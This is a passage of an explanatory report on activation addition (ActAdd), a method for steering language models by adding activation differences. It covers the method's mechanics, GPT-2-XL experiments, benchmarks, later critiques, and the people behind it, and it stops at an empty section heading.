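# Activation addition and what Anthropic and OpenAI took from it

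## What is a steering vector?

A steering vector is a list of numbers that a researcher uses to change what a language model writes, by adding it to the model's internal state while the model is running. This doesn't change the model's stored parameters, so the old behaviour returns when the vector is removed.

In May 2023 a group of independent researchers and trainees posted a way of making steering vectors that takes little compute on LessWrong, an online forum where a lot of AI safety research first appears. The paper that grew out of the post, *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023), called the method activation addition, or ActAdd. It takes the difference between a model's internal states on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and adds that difference to the model's state on a third. Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies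 that make the Claude and GPT models, have since published their own steering research. How much of that research goes back to the 2023 method is a question of fact, but it is easy to confuse what a paper does with what it cites and what its authors would have done anyway.

### Inside a language model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. Software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Each run of the model is called a forward pass.

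GPT-2-XL, which Turner and colleagues used in their early experiments, is a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. The prompt "I hate you because" becomes five tokens, including the usual start-of-text marker. At each of the five positions, the model holds 1,600 numbers, which at first encode little more than the token and its place in the sequence. These numbers then pass through 48 layers, each with two parts. The attention part carries information from earlier positions to later ones, so the numbers at "because" can reflect the "hate" two places back. The other part, a small feed-forward network, transforms the numbers at each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the numbers at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

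The parameters, or weights, are the same for every prompt. An activation is a vector of numbers that the model uses those weights to compute for a particular prompt, at one layer and one token position. Counting only the activations that enter each layer, our five tokens give 240 activations of 1,600 numbers each.

One detail of this design matters more than the others. A layer does not overwrite the numbers it receives. It reads them, computes something, and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a paper from Anthropic, call the running total at each position the residual stream. Writing h₀ for the initial numbers, the state after layer ℓ is

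h_ℓ = h₀ + (what layer 1 added) + … + (what layer ℓ added)

The formula leaves out the rescaling that each layer applies to its input, but it is accurate enough to explain why steering is possible. Each layer adds its output to the stream, so a researcher who adds a vector is doing the same kind of arithmetic. As Elhage and colleagues point out, information in the stream also persists unless a later layer deletes it. A vector added just before layer 6 is therefore still available to layer 20, and attention can carry its effects to later positions, including those of tokens the model has not yet generated.

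### Concepts as directions

Steering a model also requires choosing which vector to add. Single numbers mostly don't stand for single concepts, so it is unlikely that one of the 1,600 is the "affection" number. Individual neurons often respond to several concepts that look unrelated to a human reader, and no operation in the residual stream singles out individual coordinates, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

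The more successful guess is that a concept corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular mixture of all 1,600 numbers. Researchers call this the linear representation hypothesis. If it is right, how far an activation extends along the direction (its projection) measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding more of the direction pushes the model's behaviour towards the concept.

The arithmetic is easier to see with two numbers instead of 1,600. Suppose the direction for affection is (0.6, 0.8), which has length one, and the activation at "because" is (1, 2). The projection is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. Adding five times the direction changes the activation to (4, 6) and the projection to 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 6 = 7.2. The projection would rise by the same five from any starting point, which is why a single fixed vector can be used for every prompt. The multiplier, here five, is called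 the coefficient.

The geometry guarantees only the higher reading. Whether the later layers then produce more affectionate text has to be tested, as Turner and colleagues did. Without steering, their model continued "I hate you because" with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". With the "Love" minus "Hate" vector added, it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

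Barez and colleagues separate a strong version of the hypothesis, that directions are the best description of every concept, from a weak version, that they work for some concepts. The strong version faces many counterexamples, including features that spread over several interacting subspaces. As evidence for the weak version, they cite the success of steering, among other things. Steering is a real test even though the hypothesis motivates it, because the intervention could easily have produced gibberish. The test is limited, though. Barez and colleagues point out that a direction that makes a model refuse requests need not be the only place where the model represents refusal, nor the whole of that representation.

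The weak version may be enough for practical purposes. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) argue that steering requires only approximate linear structure, stable enough for an addition to have a predictable effect. They also warn that concepts overlap in activation space, so pushing along one direction can disturb other concepts.

### How steering differs from prompting and fine-tuning

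Some authors use "steering" for any way of directing a model, including careful prompting. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026), like most of the literature on steering vectors, uses the word only for changes to a model's activations while it runs.

Ostermann and colleagues distinguish prompting, fine-tuning and steering by what each one changes. Prompting changes the input, fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) changes the weights, and steering changes the activations while leaving the input and weights as they are. To make GPT-2-XL kinder about "you", one could put a sentence about kindness in front of the prompt, train the model further on affectionate text, or add a vector to its activations before layer 6.

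Fine-tuning takes more resources than steering or prompting and is the hardest to undo. Steering usually needs less data and adds little computation at run time, according to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), and it can be switched off between requests. Prompting takes just as few resources and is just as reversible. Part of steering's advantage over prompting is that a steering vector's coefficient can take any value, including negative ones, whereas a word is either in the prompt or not.

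Several groups have also found steering fragile and very sensitive to the coefficient, and a value that works for one input often works badly for the next. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) collected more than 130 papers for *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*. They conclude that these methods tend to control behaviour better than prompting or fine-tuning, but list reliability among the open problems. Ostermann and colleagues describe steering by differences as precise, efficient and reversible, but find mixed evidence on whether its effects generalise and whether several vectors combine well. The more cautious reading seems safer, because the people who propose a method are usually the ones who report how it compares with others.

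### Extraction and injection

Every steering method must find a vector and then use it. Wehner and colleagues organize their survey around these two steps, which they call "representation identification" and "representation control". Shorter names for them are extraction and injection.

There are three broad ways to extract a steering vector. The first, which ActAdd uses, is to run the model on texts that do and do not involve the concept, record the activations and compare them. The second is to specify the desired output and search for a vector that produces it, typically by gradient descent, the step-by-step optimisation that also trains neural networks. The third is to have a second network learn many directions without targeting a particular concept, then look through them afterwards, as researchers do with sparse autoencoders.

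Injecting a steering vector requires choosing the layer, the token positions, the coefficient, and whether to add the vector or use it another way. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) gives the plain additive form as replacing an activation h with h + αv, where v is the steering vector and α is the coefficient.

Ye and colleagues also give good evidence that extraction and injection are separate steps. In three openly available models of seven to nine billion parameters, they kept the injection procedure fixed and changed only the activations they built the vector from. The tasks included making a model mention cats or coffee, answer in emoji, or refuse. A second model judged the outputs, and an answer counted as a success only if it showed the target behaviour and remained readable. Vectors from the last token of a prompt requesting the behaviour succeeded 48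 per cent of the time on average, compared with 20 per cent for vectors averaged over answers that display it. Both figures are for the best layer and strength the researchers found, so results in ordinary use would be lower, but the gap comes from extraction.

Steering methods can extract a vector in similar ways but inject it differently, or the reverse. Contrastive activation addition (CAA), described by Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, is closely related to ActAdd. Both methods subtract activations, but CAA averages the difference over many pairs of examples, while ActAdd uses one pair of prompts. CAA then adds the vector at every position after the user's prompt, while ActAdd adds it at only some positions. In 2022, researchers whom Turner and colleagues cite as predecessors had already added vectors to a model's activations in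 a similar way, but they found the vectors by gradient descent rather than by subtracting activations.

Nearly all steering methods add a vector to the activations, so a company paper that does this too is only weak evidence of ActAdd's influence. A shared method of obtaining the vector, by subtracting activations on contrasting inputs, is much stronger evidence.

### MATS and what counts as outside

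Some of the 2023 group came through MATS (Machine Learning Alignment & Theory Scholars), a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. In 2023 it was still called SERI MATS, after the Stanford initiative that had helped start it. MATS describes itself as an educational research nonprofit. Participants work in Berkeley and London. According to MATS's *Program Overview*, they spend one to two hours a week with a mentor and have further contact by message. They are therefore not employees in the ordinary sense, and they do most of the work without supervision.

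People and ideas can move easily from the programme into the companies, however. MATS's *Summer 2026* page, which announces a cohort of 120 fellows and 100 mentors, lists Anthropic's Alignment Science team among the groups that fellows may join. By MATS's own count, three quarters of those who finished before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security.

In this report, work is "outside" if the people who did it were not employed at a frontier AI company at the time. The current version of the ActAdd paper has seven authors, one of whom lists Anthropic as an affiliation. That affiliation shows where the author worked when the paper took its present form, which may not be where they worked during the research. Steering requires access to a model's activations, so outside researchers had to work on models with public weights, such as GPT-2-XL, while a company could steer its own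 unreleased models.

### Three questions for each company paper

Readers can check the methods section to see whether the paper uses the same extraction and the same injection. It may well share only one of the two steps.

It is just as easy to check whether a paper cites the 2023 work, but papers vary a great deal in what they credit it for. In their review of earlier research, Ye and colleagues list the ActAdd paper alongside eight other works on constructing a steering intervention. Wehner and colleagues present it as one of two starting points for activation steering. If a paper cites only CAA, any influence from ActAdd is indirect.

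Neither of the other answers settles whether the 2023 work caused the company's work. Authors cite papers they found after finishing their experiments, and they sometimes leave out the conversation that gave them the idea. Better evidence would be a statement by the authors about where they started, a person who worked on both projects, or code and data that passed from one to the other. Even then, the company might have developed its method without the 2023 work. Turner and colleagues report, for example, that another group, working on truthfulness, independently developed a technique much like theirs.

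## How does activation addition work, and what did its experiments show?

Activation addition requires no training, only a model that exposes its activations, a layer, a coefficient, and two short prompts that differ in the property of interest. Turner and colleagues found most of their example pairs within minutes, and much of the method's appeal in 2023 was that anyone with a suitable graphics card could quickly test an idea. Researchers who steer with activation differences now usually average over many pairs instead of using just one.

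### The steps

For example, a researcher might use the steering prompts "Love" and "Hate" with the user's prompt "I hate you because". The two steering prompts must have the same number of tokens because the method subtracts their activations position by position. GPT-2 reads "Love" as one token but splits "Hate" into "H" and "ate", so the researcher pads "Love" on the right with a space. Each steering prompt is then three tokens long, counting the start-of-text marker.

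The model then runs on both prompts, and the researcher saves the activations just before the chosen layer, here layer 6. That gives three vectors of 1,600 numbers for each prompt. Subtracting the "Hate" vectors from the "Love" vectors leaves three differences. The difference at the start marker is always zero because both prompts begin with the same marker and attention carries information only forwards. The other two are "Love" minus "H", and the space minus "ate". The "Love" minus "Hate" vector, as people call it, is therefore a short sequence of vectors, one for each position.

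Finally, the model runs on the user's prompt. When it reaches layer 6, the software multiplies the differences by the coefficient c and adds them to the activations, starting from the front of the prompt:

h′ = h + c(h₊ − h₋)

Here h is the activation at one position of the user's prompt, h₊ and h₋ are the activations at the matching position of the positive and negative steering prompts, and h′ is the activation that replaces h as the layer's input. With c = 5, the method subtracts the "H" activation from the "Love" activation, multiplies the result by five, and adds it at "I". At "hate", it adds five times the result of subtracting the "ate" activation from that of the space. It adds nothing at "you" or "because". The remaining layers run as usual, and their attention brings the altered information to "because", where the model predicts the first new word. The method adds nothing at the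 generated tokens either, so the vector influences them only through attention to the front of the prompt.

Later summaries tend to simplify this. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, describes ActAdd as adding its vector at one token position, which is true only when each steering prompt is a single token long. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, correctly say that it uses the same coefficient wherever it intervenes, as do the other methods they group it with. But their formula for the group adds one fixed vector to the tokens of the response, and ActAdd adds nothing to those tokens.

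The additions can start at different positions in the prompt. In an early test, the group added a "wedding" vector at the front, middle or end of a prompt and generated 100 completions for each position. The completions contained an average of 0.70, 0.81 and 0.87 wedding-related words, respectively. Adding the vector at the end had the strongest effect but also broke the grammar. For example, after "I went up to my friend and said", the steered model's top candidate for the next word was "party". The group suspected that the model can't recover from an addition at the last position because it chooses its next token there. In the preprint, Turner and colleagues always started at the front.

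The researchers chose the layer and coefficient by a simple search, usually over layers 6 to 24 and coefficients from 3 to 20. Settings that worked for one vector often worked for similar ones in the same model. More abstract vectors seemed to need later layers. "Love" minus "Hate" worked best when added just before layer 6, and a conspiracy-theory vector worked best just before layer 23.

### A worked example with one number per token

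The group explained the addition with a toy version of GPT-2-XL in which every activation is a single number. The user's prompt is "I love dogs", which is four tokens including the start marker. Just before layer 6, their activations are −10, 20, 35 and 5. The steering prompt is " wedding", with a leading space because GPT-2 stores the space and the word together as one token. Its activations at the same point are −10 for the start marker and 36 for the word.

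With a coefficient of 1, the software adds −10 and +36 to the first two positions, and the activations become −20, 56, 35 and 5. With a coefficient of 2, the additions double to −20 and +72, and the activations become −30, 92, 35 and 5. Layer 6 then takes the new activations as input, and the run continues.

This toy example leaves out the subtraction. One reader of the original post asked why the marker's −10 was added at all, since it holds no information about weddings. With a pair of prompts, subtracting one prompt's activations from the other's cancels the −10, because both prompts begin with the marker. Suppose the negative prompt is a single space, and its activation at the second position is 6 (an invented number). The differences are then −10 − (−10) = 0 and 36 − 6 = 30, so only the second position changes.

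### What the vectors did to GPT-2-XL

In the group's best-known result, adding "Love" minus "Hate" before layer 6 with a coefficient of 5 made the model continue "I hate you because" with a declaration of affection. Adding "Anger" minus "Calm" before layer 20 with a coefficient of 10 made it continue "I think you're" with a stream of abuse. Other pairs changed the content more than the mood. With "Bush did 9/11 because" minus a space, added before layer 23 with a coefficient of 1, the model continued "Barack Obama was born in" with "a secret CIA prison".

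Turner and colleagues picked the opening "Love" example as the best of 30 completions, and each of the other examples as the best of three. They used 30 for "Love" because they wanted a striking change of sentiment without jarring profanity, and thought three would have been enough if profanity had been acceptable. They also fixed their sampling settings in advance, checked that the results held with two other random seeds, and reran everything with settings that an outside researcher had chosen without knowing theirs. Those are decent precautions against lucky sampling, but the group also tried out pairs until it found ones that worked. The examples are therefore good evidence that steering with one pair is possible, but they don't show how often a new pair will succeed.

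The measurements are more informative, and most of them use one vector, "weddings" minus a space. On the prompt "I'm excited because I'm going to a", this vector made "wedding" the most likely next word. Words unrelated to weddings, such as "game" and "conference", became less likely, while neutral words such as "party" barely changed in probability. The group measured the total change in the model's predictions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and broke it down by token. The token "wedding" contributed 0.781, and the next largest contribution was 0.024, from the token that begins "bridal".

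Turner and colleagues then measured how often the model brought up weddings unprompted. At the best layer, layer 6, more than 90 per cent of completions contained a wedding-related word, against about 2 per cent without steering. That figure may be fragile, because the earlier test of positions, which used the singular "wedding" at the same layer and coefficient, averaged 0.70 wedding words per completion, so at most 70 of its 100 completions can have contained one. The group also tested other topics, using GPT-3.5 to judge relevance. At a coefficient of 2, single-word vectors raised the share of on-topic completions by 5 to 20 percentage points for every topic except art.

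The group tested whether a "weddings" vector improved the model's predictions of wedding text without worsening its predictions of other text. They used perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. They asked GPT-4 for one essay on the wedding industry and one on shipping, split both into sentences, and divided the steered model's perplexity by the unsteered model's. A good vector should bring this ratio below 1 on wedding text and leave it at 1 on other text. The "weddings" vector did both when added before layers 10 to 17. Results for an encyclopedia text on Macedonia and a recipe for vegan banana bread resembled those for shipping. For the preprint, Turner and colleagues repeated the test on 300,000 web documents, half of them related to weddings, and got the same result.

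They also tested the model's general knowledge with nearly 30,000 fill-in-the-blank sentences, such as one about what a salad spinner removes. Adding the wedding vector barely changed how often the model's top guesses included the right answer.

These good results came from a gentler intervention than the striking examples used. The perplexity tests mostly used a coefficient of 1 before layer 16. Additions before layer 9 made the shipping text noticeably harder to predict, and "Love" minus "Hate" was added before layer 6. At layer 16, coefficients above 3 began to damage the model's predictions, while "Anger" minus "Calm" used a coefficient of 10 at layer 20. The group conceded that some of its demonstrations probably degraded the model.

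A second vector, "worst" minus a space, was less precise. The group tested it on sentences from reviews of a Las Vegas buffet. As intended, it made negative reviews more predictable than neutral ones, and neutral ones more predictable than positive ones. But it lowered the perplexity of all three, so in effect it also made the model assign higher probability to restaurant reviews in general.

### Is it more than an extra word?

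Turner and colleagues tested whether adding a "weddings" vector has the same effect as putting the word "weddings" in the prompt. In one condition, they added the vector for "weddings" minus a space before layer 16, with a coefficient of 1. In the other, they left the model unchanged and put the token "weddings" in front of each sentence.

| Perplexity relative to the unmodified model | Vector added | Word put in front |
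|---|---|---|
| Wedding-related text | 0.875 | 0.890 |
| Other text | 0.994 | 1.132 |

Both interventions made wedding text easier to predict by about the same amount. On other text, the extra word raised perplexity by 13 per cent, while the vector left it almost unchanged. This is good evidence that the two are not equivalent, but it does not show that steering beats prompting, since nobody who wanted a model to discuss weddings would put the bare word in front of an unrelated sentence. The group acknowledged that a sensible person would write an instruction instead, and would likewise look for a better vector.

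A related worry is that the layers before the injection point contribute nothing, and that the effect comes from the raw word embeddings, the numbers the model starts from before any layer has run. The group took the difference between the embeddings of "Anger" and "Calm" and added it before layer 20 with a coefficient of 10. The completions were no angrier than usual. When they took the difference from just before layer 2 instead, the model became angrier on some samples and complimentary on others. Early activations are much smaller than later ones, so a vector built from them gives a smaller push, which weakens the embedding result. The group corrected for this in the layer-2 vector by enlarging it about 2.9 times to match the size of the layer-20 vector. It then worked better, though still not as well as the layer-20 vector. The layers before the injection point therefore seem to build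 something that the steering relies on.

At a coefficient of 10, the "Anger" minus "Calm" vector is nearly ten times as large as the activations it is added to. Because each layer rescales its input, the group roughly estimated that about 90 per cent of what the later layers received at those positions came from the vector rather than the prompt. Perhaps any vector that large would make a model produce angry text.

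Turner and colleagues tested random vectors scaled to the size of the anger vector. At a coefficient of 1, they saw no real change in the completions. At 10, the content drifted (the model began to refer to Shrek as female), but the text stayed about as coherent as before. Across dozens of prompts, the anger vector changed the model's predictions less than a random vector of the same size did. The vector's direction therefore matters, and GPT-2-XL tolerates a surprising amount of noise.

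One experiment remains hard to explain. The researchers added only some of the 1,600 numbers in the wedding vector, expecting that the shortened vector would point in a useless direction. Alex Turner, who led the work, thought there was a 75 per cent chance that using half the numbers would fail. Instead, the number of wedding words rose fairly smoothly as they added more of the vector, and on one prompt the first 1,120 numbers produced more wedding words than the full set. The researchers offered a speculative explanation but admitted that it did not account for the result on that prompt.

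### What did not work

Some pairs failed. The group spent about an hour looking for a vector that would make GPT-2-XL write French. Adding "Je m'appelle" minus "My name is" before layer 6 with a coefficient of 5 produced English text about a mare and a donkey called "appelle". A reader then got further with the smaller GPT-2 by adding up 56 vectors, built from sentences that switch from English to French partway through. The output looked like French but made little sense, possibly because the smaller model could not write coherent French without steering either.

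Conditional instructions failed as well. The group tried to make the model follow every mention of "goose" with a special shout by subtracting "I can say goose" from a sentence stating that rule. The steered model wrote broken English with no trace of the rule. In the group's experience, a vector could make a model mention some of the steering prompt's subject matter but not follow its instructions.

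Whether other vectors worked depended on small details. "Anger" minus "Calm" was effective, but the same words in lower case had little impact, even though that vector was about as large. Slight rewordings of a pair that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome mostly failed, for no clear reason. It was just as hard to predict which coefficients would work. "Anger" minus "Calm" still gave readable text at 2,000, while a vector made from "I talk about weddings constantly" and its negation ruined the output at 100. Rescaling explains why the text stayed readable at 2,000, because once the vector dominates a position, making it larger has no further effect on the later layers. It doesn't explain why the other pair failed at 100. One reader guessed that someone who says "I do not talk about weddings constantly" probably does, which would make the two sentences nearly the same and their difference an odd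 vector.

Activation addition also sometimes failed on other models. Turner and colleagues got much the same results with the wedding vector on the six-billion-parameter GPT-J. On the 13-billion-parameter version of the first Llama, they show results for five pairs that had worked on GPT-2-XL. The love and praise vectors worked again, but the anger vector, the Eiffel Tower vector and one against talking about injuries did not. They had kept the layers and coefficients from GPT-2-XL, though, so searching for new ones might have made some of these vectors work.

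The group reported that adding "Love" without subtracting "Hate" works badly, which is the most contested of the method's failures. When they added "Love" alone before layer 6 with a coefficient of 10, the completions were rather unloving. If this holds in general, it matters a good deal, because the contrast between two prompts distinguishes the method from simply adding one prompt's activations.

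A reader of the post doubted that pairing helped, so he generated completions with five times "Love" and with five times "Love" minus "Hate", and rated them without knowing which was which. He found plain "Love" more loving 15 times and the paired version 12 times, with several ties. He found each more coherent 13 times. Turner replied that the evidence for pairing came from early trials, probably with other prompts, and that he had no experiment to cite.

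One person's ratings of a few dozen completions don't settle whether subtracting "Hate" helps, and the two tests used different coefficients. But there is little evidence that it does help. In the preprint, Turner and colleagues repeat that "Love" alone is ineffective, but their example is "Love" minus a space, added before layer 10 with a coefficient of 3. The successful "Love" minus "Hate" used a different layer and coefficient as well as a different negative prompt, so the comparison can't show which of the three was responsible. The example also fits poorly with the original post, where the group had recommended subtracting a space as an easy improvement. The benefit of subtracting "Hate" from "Love" is therefore unproven. There is still a reason to subtract something, since it removes whatever the two prompts have in common, such as the activation at the start marker.

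### The benchmarks in the preprint

By its last version, the preprint had extended its experiments from GPT-2-XL to two larger models from Meta, OPT (6.7 billion parameters) and LLaMA-3 (8 billion). Turner and colleagues used the "Love" and "Hate" pair for both benchmark tasks and compared ActAdd with other ways of controlling text.

For toxicity, they randomly drew 1,000 prompts from a collection of prompts that tend to provoke offensive continuations, had each model continue them, and scored the results with Perspective, an automatic toxicity rater. They repeated the draw five times to test for statistical significance. For sentiment, the models continued 1,000 film reviews with the aim of ending on the opposite opinion, and a separate classifier judged whether they had.

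The main comparison methods were PREADD, which contrasts the model's predictions with and without an added prefix, and FUDGE, which uses a trained classifier to guide each word choice. PREADD has two variants, S and D. Lower is better for toxicity, and higher is better in the other two columns.

| Method | Toxicity | Negative to positive | Positive to negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, unsteered | 0.134 | 0.445 | 0.175 |
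| OPT, prompting | 0.200 | 0.365 | 0.307 |
| OPT, ActAdd | 0.112 | 0.564 | 0.432 |
| OPT, PREADD-S | 0.134 | 0.624 | 0.631 |
| OPT, PREADD-D | 0.122 | – | – |
| FUDGE | 0.128 | 0.551 | 0.532 |
| LLaMA-3, unsteered | 0.114 | 0.417 | 0.138 |
| LLaMA-3, ActAdd | 0.108 | 0.669 | 0.268 |

The most trustworthy comparison is between each model with and without steering, and ActAdd helped every time. With a vector made from only two words, it cut OPT's toxicity by about a sixth and LLaMA-3's by about a twentieth, and it raised the share of reviews that LLaMA-3 turned positive from 42 to 67 per cent.

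Activation addition lowered the quality of the models' text. Turner and colleagues measured disfluency as the perplexity that an OpenAI model assigned to the continuations. In the sentiment task, steering raised OPT's disfluency from about 9 to between 21 and 24. Steering LLaMA-3 to turn reviews positive raised its disfluency from 6.1 to 15.2. Its continuations also drifted away from the subject of the review, and their similarity to the prompt fell from 0.426 to 0.275. Steering reduced fluency much less in the toxicity task, at least for LLaMA-3, whose disfluency rose only from 6.3 to 6.7.

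The claim that ActAdd was the state of the art is harder to accept. On toxicity, it beat every other method tested on OPT. On sentiment, its best score (0.669) came from LLaMA-3, a newer model than any used with the other methods. On OPT, PREADD-S scored higher than ActAdd in both directions (0.624 against 0.564 and 0.631 against 0.432), but its text was far less fluent. FUDGE also scored higher than ActAdd on OPT at turning positive reviews negative, with about the same disfluency (25.1 against 24.2).

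Even these comparisons are unreliable, because most of the rivals' numbers came from earlier papers with different settings. For ActAdd, Turner and colleagues sampled only from the most likely words, those that together made up 30 per cent of the probability, and penalised repetition. The earlier papers sampled from all words and had no penalty. Sampling from the most likely words makes text more predictable, which gives ActAdd an advantage on fluency. PREADD's fluency scores also came from a different OpenAI model, since withdrawn. The prompting baseline actually made OPT more toxic, so beating it is little evidence that ActAdd would beat a well-written instruction to a modern chat model.

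The preprint also has a smaller error in the text of an appendix, which says that ActAdd raised positive classifications on OPT by 21 points. The table shows a rise from 0.445 to 0.564, or 12 points. The 25-point rise that the appendix reports for LLaMA-3 matches the table.

Turner and colleagues did not compare ActAdd with fine-tuning, because they wanted to consider only lighter methods. They also did not examine how ActAdd affects reasoning. They acknowledged that it is less convenient than prompting because users must choose a layer and a coefficient.

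### How researchers regard single pairs now

In December 2023 Rimsky and colleagues criticised ActAdd's reliance on a single pair of prompts. They objected that it did not work consistently across behaviours, was not robust to changes in the prompts, and had only been tried on GPT-2-XL. Later experiments on OPT and LLaMA-3 address only the last objection. Recent papers make similar criticisms, and *AutoLexSteer* (2026), for example, calls the method "sensitive to prompt noise in its original single-pair form".

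Two prompts always differ in more than one way. "Love" and "Hate" differ in sentiment, but also in spelling and number of tokens, and the vector includes all of these differences. With many pairs, the accidental differences tend to cancel, leaving the shared one.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* measures how many pairs this takes. Joschka Braun worked with Llama 2 and 36 sets of questions about a model's behaviour and personality. For each set, he computed a reference vector from 500 pairs, then drew smaller samples and checked how closely their vectors pointed in the same direction. On most sets, the cosine similarity (which is 1 for identical directions) passed 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. Braun also compared the directions of individual pairs with the averaged vector. They mostly agreed with it for the behaviours that were easiest to steer,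 but scattered widely for the hardest, with some at right angles to it. A single pair is probably adequate for some behaviours and very unreliable for others, which fits the mixture of successes and failures on GPT-2-XL.

Other groups found similar numbers. In *VSPO* (2026), a vector for expertise improved quickly over the first 100 to 150 pairs and then levelled off. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) uses about 50 pairs for each behaviour. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), a vector for a vegan persona tolerated higher coefficients when it came from more examples, although the average difference shrank as examples were added. The paper concludes that collecting more pairs is better than searching for the most sharply contrasting one, roughly the opposite of how people used ActAdd in 2023.

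Using more pairs solves only part of the problem. Heyman and Vandeputte note that steering methods, including those that average over many pairs, still often do worse than prompting, and they attribute this to the fixed coefficient. When they prompted a small Llama model to flatter the user, the prompt changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. So they trained a steering method to set its strength separately for each token. It outperformed the existing steering methods and compared well with prompting on two of their three benchmarks.

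It is also unsettled whether a plain average is the best way to build a vector. Akar cites conflicting results but uses the average because he considers it simple and well supported. He built his vector for answering in German from many pairs of German and English texts, and used it on small chat models with up to four billion parameters. The 2023 group could not find a vector for this kind of language switch in an hour, though Akar's models are far better at German than GPT-2-XL was at French.

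## Who developed it, and how did it get from a forum post to published papers?

Activation addition began in early 2023, when Alex Turner and a few collaborators were studying a small neural network that moves a simulated mouse through a maze towards a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese had always been near the top-right corner, so the network could have learned to look for cheese, to head for the corner, or to do some of each. The group wanted to change which of these it did without retraining it.

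They recorded the network's activations on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, and called the difference the "cheese vector". When they subtracted this vector from the activations as the network ran, the mouse ignored the cheese. When they added a second vector, the "top-right vector", the mouse was drawn to the corner. They also applied both changes at once, and the two did not seem to interfere with each other. The post about the top-right vector appeared on 31 March 2023, according to *Activation Engineering*, the LessWrong forum's index page on the subject.

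In the first version of *Activation Addition* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues trace the technique to this project. The project already used the two inputs, the subtraction and the addition, though its maze network had little in common with GPT-2-XL. It was a convolutional network, a design that researchers mostly use for images. It had learned from rewards for reaching the cheese, and it chose moves rather than words.

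The cheese vector also helped the group learn how the network worked. At the layer where the vector had the most effect, they found parts of the network that tracked the cheese's position. By setting a single activation there to 5.5, they could often send the mouse to a place they chose.

### Why they looked at activations

The group called itself the shard theory model internals team. Turner and Quintin Pope had proposed shard theory, a hypothesis about how trained networks come to have goals. It holds that a network has several "shards" rather than a single overarching goal, and that each shard becomes active in certain contexts.

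Julian Schulz, who gave the group feedback and later co-authored the CAA paper, explained why this makes activations a good place to intervene. A network's activations carry information about its current situation, while its weights stay the same across situations. If the situation determines which goal is active, that goal must show up in the activations, and a researcher should be able to change it there. Schulz expected that it would be harder to steer a network towards a goal for which it had no shard.

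Turner later set out three conditions for making a language model more helpful with activation additions. The model's weights must already contain whatever produces helpful behaviour. Adding some direction to the activations must trigger that behaviour without changing much else. And there must be a pair of inputs whose activations differ mainly along that direction. Because of the first condition, he did not expect activation additions to replace training on human feedback. He saw the third as the main practical problem, since nobody knew which pairs would satisfy it.

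The maze results fit shard theory but are weak evidence for it. A network with one complicated goal could also keep track of the cheese in its activations, and it would probably respond to losing that information much as the maze network did.

The theory also shaped the technique's first name, "algebraic value editing". Thomas Kwa, an alignment researcher who otherwise admired the GPT-2-XL work, found the name pretentious because nobody knows what a model's values are. Turner replied that he had stopped using it for that reason, and that it survived only in the code repository and some prediction markets about the project. In August the group announced its paper in a forum post, *ActAdd*, and described the old name as "theory-laden". The new name, "activation addition", describes what the technique does, such as adding a vector that makes GPT-2-XL talk about weddings, without assuming that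 the model has values to edit.

### The GPT-2-XL post and its authors

The GPT-2-XL post followed on 13 May 2023, six weeks after the top-right vector post. It has 439 points and 98 comments on LessWrong, compared with 69 points and 20 comments for a later steering post by another researcher. Kwa called the GPT-2-XL post the most impressive concrete achievement in alignment he had seen, but twelve days later he ranked training on human feedback above it. A moderator who selected the post for wider promotion wrote that it was very uncertain how useful the idea would be.

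Five people wrote the post. Gavin Leech joined them for the paper, and the group published a list of who did what for each.

| Person | Part in the May post | Part in the August paper | Affiliation in the first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Turner | Had the idea, led the team, designed many experiments, found many of the vectors | Coordinated the work, secured funding | SERI MATS |
| Monte MacDiarmid | Wrote code, ran experiments, produced the measurements | Ran the additional experiments | Independent |
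| David Udell | Wrote and edited much of the text, produced the sample outputs | Wrote the post that became the basis of the paper | Independent |
| Lisa Thiergart | Tested where in the prompt to add the vector, worked on theory | Helped manage the project | SERI MATS |
| Ulisse Mini | Built infrastructure, ran tests on another model | None listed | SERI MATS |
| Gavin Leech | None | Technical writing | University of Bristol, Arb Research |

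The post did not include Mini's tests, which used Vicuna-13B, a chat model that other researchers had made from Llama. When a reader asked about them, the group replied that activation additions worked about as well on Vicuna as on GPT-2-XL, or slightly better, while GPT-J was harder to work with for some reason.

Peli Grietzer, who chose his own settings for the group's rerun of its demonstrations, was not one of the five, but he had written the main maze study with Turner and Thiergart. His check still guards against results that depended on lucky settings, but it was less independent than an outsider's would have been.

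The money came from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that mostly supports individuals and small teams working on risks from advanced technology. The group acknowledged no funding from an AI company.

Several of the authors later moved to larger organisations. In the fourth version of the paper, Turner lists Google DeepMind as his affiliation, MacDiarmid lists Anthropic, and Thiergart lists the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that was among the first to work on AI alignment. The method and its main experiments already existed in August 2023, when no author listed a company that builds frontier models, so ActAdd was not a company product. Within about a year, however, MacDiarmid, who had written the code for ActAdd, was working at Anthropic, and he contributed to the company's 2024 paper on steering Claude 3 Sonnet.

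### Early contact with company staff

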